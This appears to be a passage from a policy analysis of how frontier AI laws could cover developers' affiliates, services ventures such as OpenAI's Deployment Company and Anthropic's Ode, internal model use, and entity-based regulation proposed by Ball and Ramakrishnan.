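The corporate-group rule covers both companies after the split, but only while one owner controls them. If outside investors took control of the sales company, only the training company would have to test the model. Defining control to include long-term dependence, such as when a company has a single supplier and a single customer, would make it harder to avoid the rule this way, but it would also cover some companies that are truly independent.

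A rule that covered both release and use, and treated affiliates as one developer, would leave somebody responsible in all five structures. Lawmakers could add something like the "as if" rule in American banking law, so that an agency could examine a sales company's work on the model as if the developer were doing it, even if the sales company became independent.

### Services businesses that frontier developers have set up

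OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved into services that partly resemble the claims-department example. They also sell access to their models, so they would have duties under a release rule anyway.

In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was taking a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys and builds businesses it expects technology to transform. OpenAI planned to place research, product and engineering teams inside Thrive's companies, starting with accounting and IT services. *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* (Lamba and Hu, 2025) reported that OpenAI paid no money for the stake and instead agreed to provide a research team and other resources. By August 2026, Thrive had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

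In May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns and controls (OpenAI, 2026). The new company started with more than $4 billion from investors and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The new company's engineers work inside a client's organization, connecting OpenAI's models to the client's data and business processes. In July, the company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

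Also in May, Anthropic and three investment firms, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, announced a similar company for mid-sized businesses (Anthropic, 2026). The company took the name Ode in July and is built on Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). In August, Ode bought another services firm, Casper Studios (Millward, 2026).

| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode | Thrive Holdings |
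|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Builds AI systems inside clients | Builds AI systems inside clients | Buys accounting and IT firms and brings AI into them |
| Developer's position | OpenAI owns most of it and controls it | Anthropic is a founding partner | OpenAI has a stake |
| Would a corporate-group rule treat it as an affiliate? | Yes | Unclear | Only if OpenAI and Thrive share a controlling owner, or one controls the other |

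Ode shows why "control" can be hard to apply. Its founders describe it as a standalone company, but Anthropic's engineers work within its team. Its backers have committed $1.5 billion, including about $300 million each from Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Michael Parekh (August 2026). If ownership matched those amounts, each of the three would own about 20%. But voting rights may not be proportional to investment, and the founders did not say in their announcements who controls the company.

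The companies have given commercial reasons for these ventures. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that demand for its Claude models was growing faster than any single delivery method could meet. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, described a shortage of skilled partners who could help businesses adopt AI. Axios reported that developers find it harder to compete on models alone as the models become more alike. There is no public evidence that regulation influenced any of these decisions.

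These ventures mostly supply AI in ways that would count as release under a release rule, since clients' employees use the systems. For example, Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes engineers working with doctors to build tools for documentation and insurers' approvals that would fit into the way staff already work. According to The Information's headline, *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*, Ode also wants clients to pay for results. Charging for results does not in itself change who uses the model, but a company that sells results has less need to give its clients access, and the release rule depends on that access.

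### What broader wording costs

A rule that covers internal use can reach far more organizations than lawmakers intend. Suppose testing a frontier model costs $3 million. For a developer that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, that is 0.2% of the budget. A small company with a $10 million budget might download a frontier model to write software. Even if the developer had already tested the model, the release-or-use rule would require the company to test it too, which would take 30% of its budget.

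Lawmakers could fix this by exempting companies that use a model someone else has tested, as long as they don't change it much. Unreleased models would still be covered, because nobody else would have tested them. Exempting research in general would be riskier, since a developer can describe much of its internal use as research. An exemption based on spending would protect most university laboratories without requiring anyone to judge the purpose of their work.

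Some duties make little sense without customers, such as publishing the product details that SB 53 requires in a public report. If a developer updated an internal model on 250 working days a year, a rule requiring a test before each new version would cost it $750 million, or half its research budget. Lawmakers could require product details only when a model is released, and require tests of internal models at fixed intervals and after major changes.

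Internal models are also harder to monitor. A regulator can buy access to a model on sale and test it, but would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to test an internal one. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that regulating how people apply AI is broadly feasible, but that compliance with rules on frontier development is hard to verify. A data center company could confirm that a customer had used enough computing power to train a large model, but would be less able to tell what the customer did with the model afterwards. If the developer owned its data centers, no outside company would be there to confirm even the computing use.

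A duty on internal use could still be worthwhile, because companies follow many rules that inspectors rarely check, especially when employees can report violations. But a regulator would need to pay for staff who could question a developer's reports. Without them, the rule might mainly burden developers that were already careful.

### Regulating the developer as an entity

In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as organizations, instead of regulating particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

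They argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's poorly guarded research secret and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. A developer might also use two models together, one highly capable and the other weaker but trained on dangerous biological data. Testing each model separately could miss the danger of combining them.

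They compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A manufacturer usually can't make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can focus on the drug. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing and running their models after release. The comparison seems to work even better for internal models, which can change every day.

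Entity-based regulation could also avoid disputes about when a model is new. A developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, including those still in training. Between reports, it would disclose decisions likely to make its systems much more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm. This would help with the problem Kwon and Casper described, in which internal models change between assessments. The developer would still have to judge which decisions were major enough to disclose.

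Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. The options they describe range from disclosure requirements to continuous inspection like that of nuclear power plants. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors before its riskiest decisions.

Direct criticism of the paper is hard to find, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published a month earlier, warns that thresholds based on a company's characteristics could cover large companies in other industries that are only exploring AI. The warning applies strongly to a threshold based on total revenue, but less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI. Under that wording, a retailer with $50 billion in sales and $40 million in such spending would not be covered.

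A carmaker that spent $1.2 billion on a general-purpose model would meet the definition, and probably should. But lawmakers would have to limit the duties to its frontier AI work. Otherwise they would cover everything the company does, and might even apply to the software in its brakes.

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a draft of the California report, supports thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow but warns that numerical ones can become obsolete. That applies to spending thresholds as well as computation thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and that legislators without technical training can follow those changes more easily.

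They consider two objections. One is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well below the threshold. If a rival built an equally dangerous model for $300 million, the $1 billion rule would not cover it. They admit they have no very good answer for regulating such developers, but argue that the companies at the frontier would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules. That is a reasonable defense of entity-based regulation as part of a system, but not as the whole system.

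The other objection is that developers could avoid the duty by restructuring. Under the sample wording, the invented developer has the duty whether it sells access, uses the model internally or runs clients' operations, because it spends $1.5 billion on research in each case. But it could divide that research between two subsidiaries, one spending $800 million and the other $700 million. Neither would reach the $1 billion threshold, and the sample wording doesn't mention affiliates.

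Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's obligations, and labor and banking law can treat related companies as one. They add that only a few companies work at the frontier, so bad-faith evasion would be obvious.

That reply is convincing about detection but less so about enforcement. Everyone could see what the developer had done, but a court might still decide that neither subsidiary met the definition. Courts are generally reluctant to ignore the separation between companies unless there has been some abuse, and the developer might have an honest business reason for having two research subsidiaries. It would be safer to count affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 does with their revenue. The paper leaves room for this, since it refers in places to closely related groups of entities.

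Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which training one model above a threshold would subject a developer to rules about its overall conduct. They call this a possible intermediate step toward a trigger based on the company. SB 53, which California enacted later that year, works similarly for large developers, since training triggers duties that also cover security and internal use. The hybrid would cover a laboratory that spends less than $1 billion but trains a very large model, though it would also bring back the disputes about how to count computation.

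A more recent proposal in Lawfare would make every frontier developer follow the rules of a self-regulatory organization. The organization would enforce its rules directly, and a developer could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle developers, and the proposal relies on careful governance design to prevent both. As with the $1 billion threshold, there would be a question of whether the membership rule covers a developer's subsidiaries.
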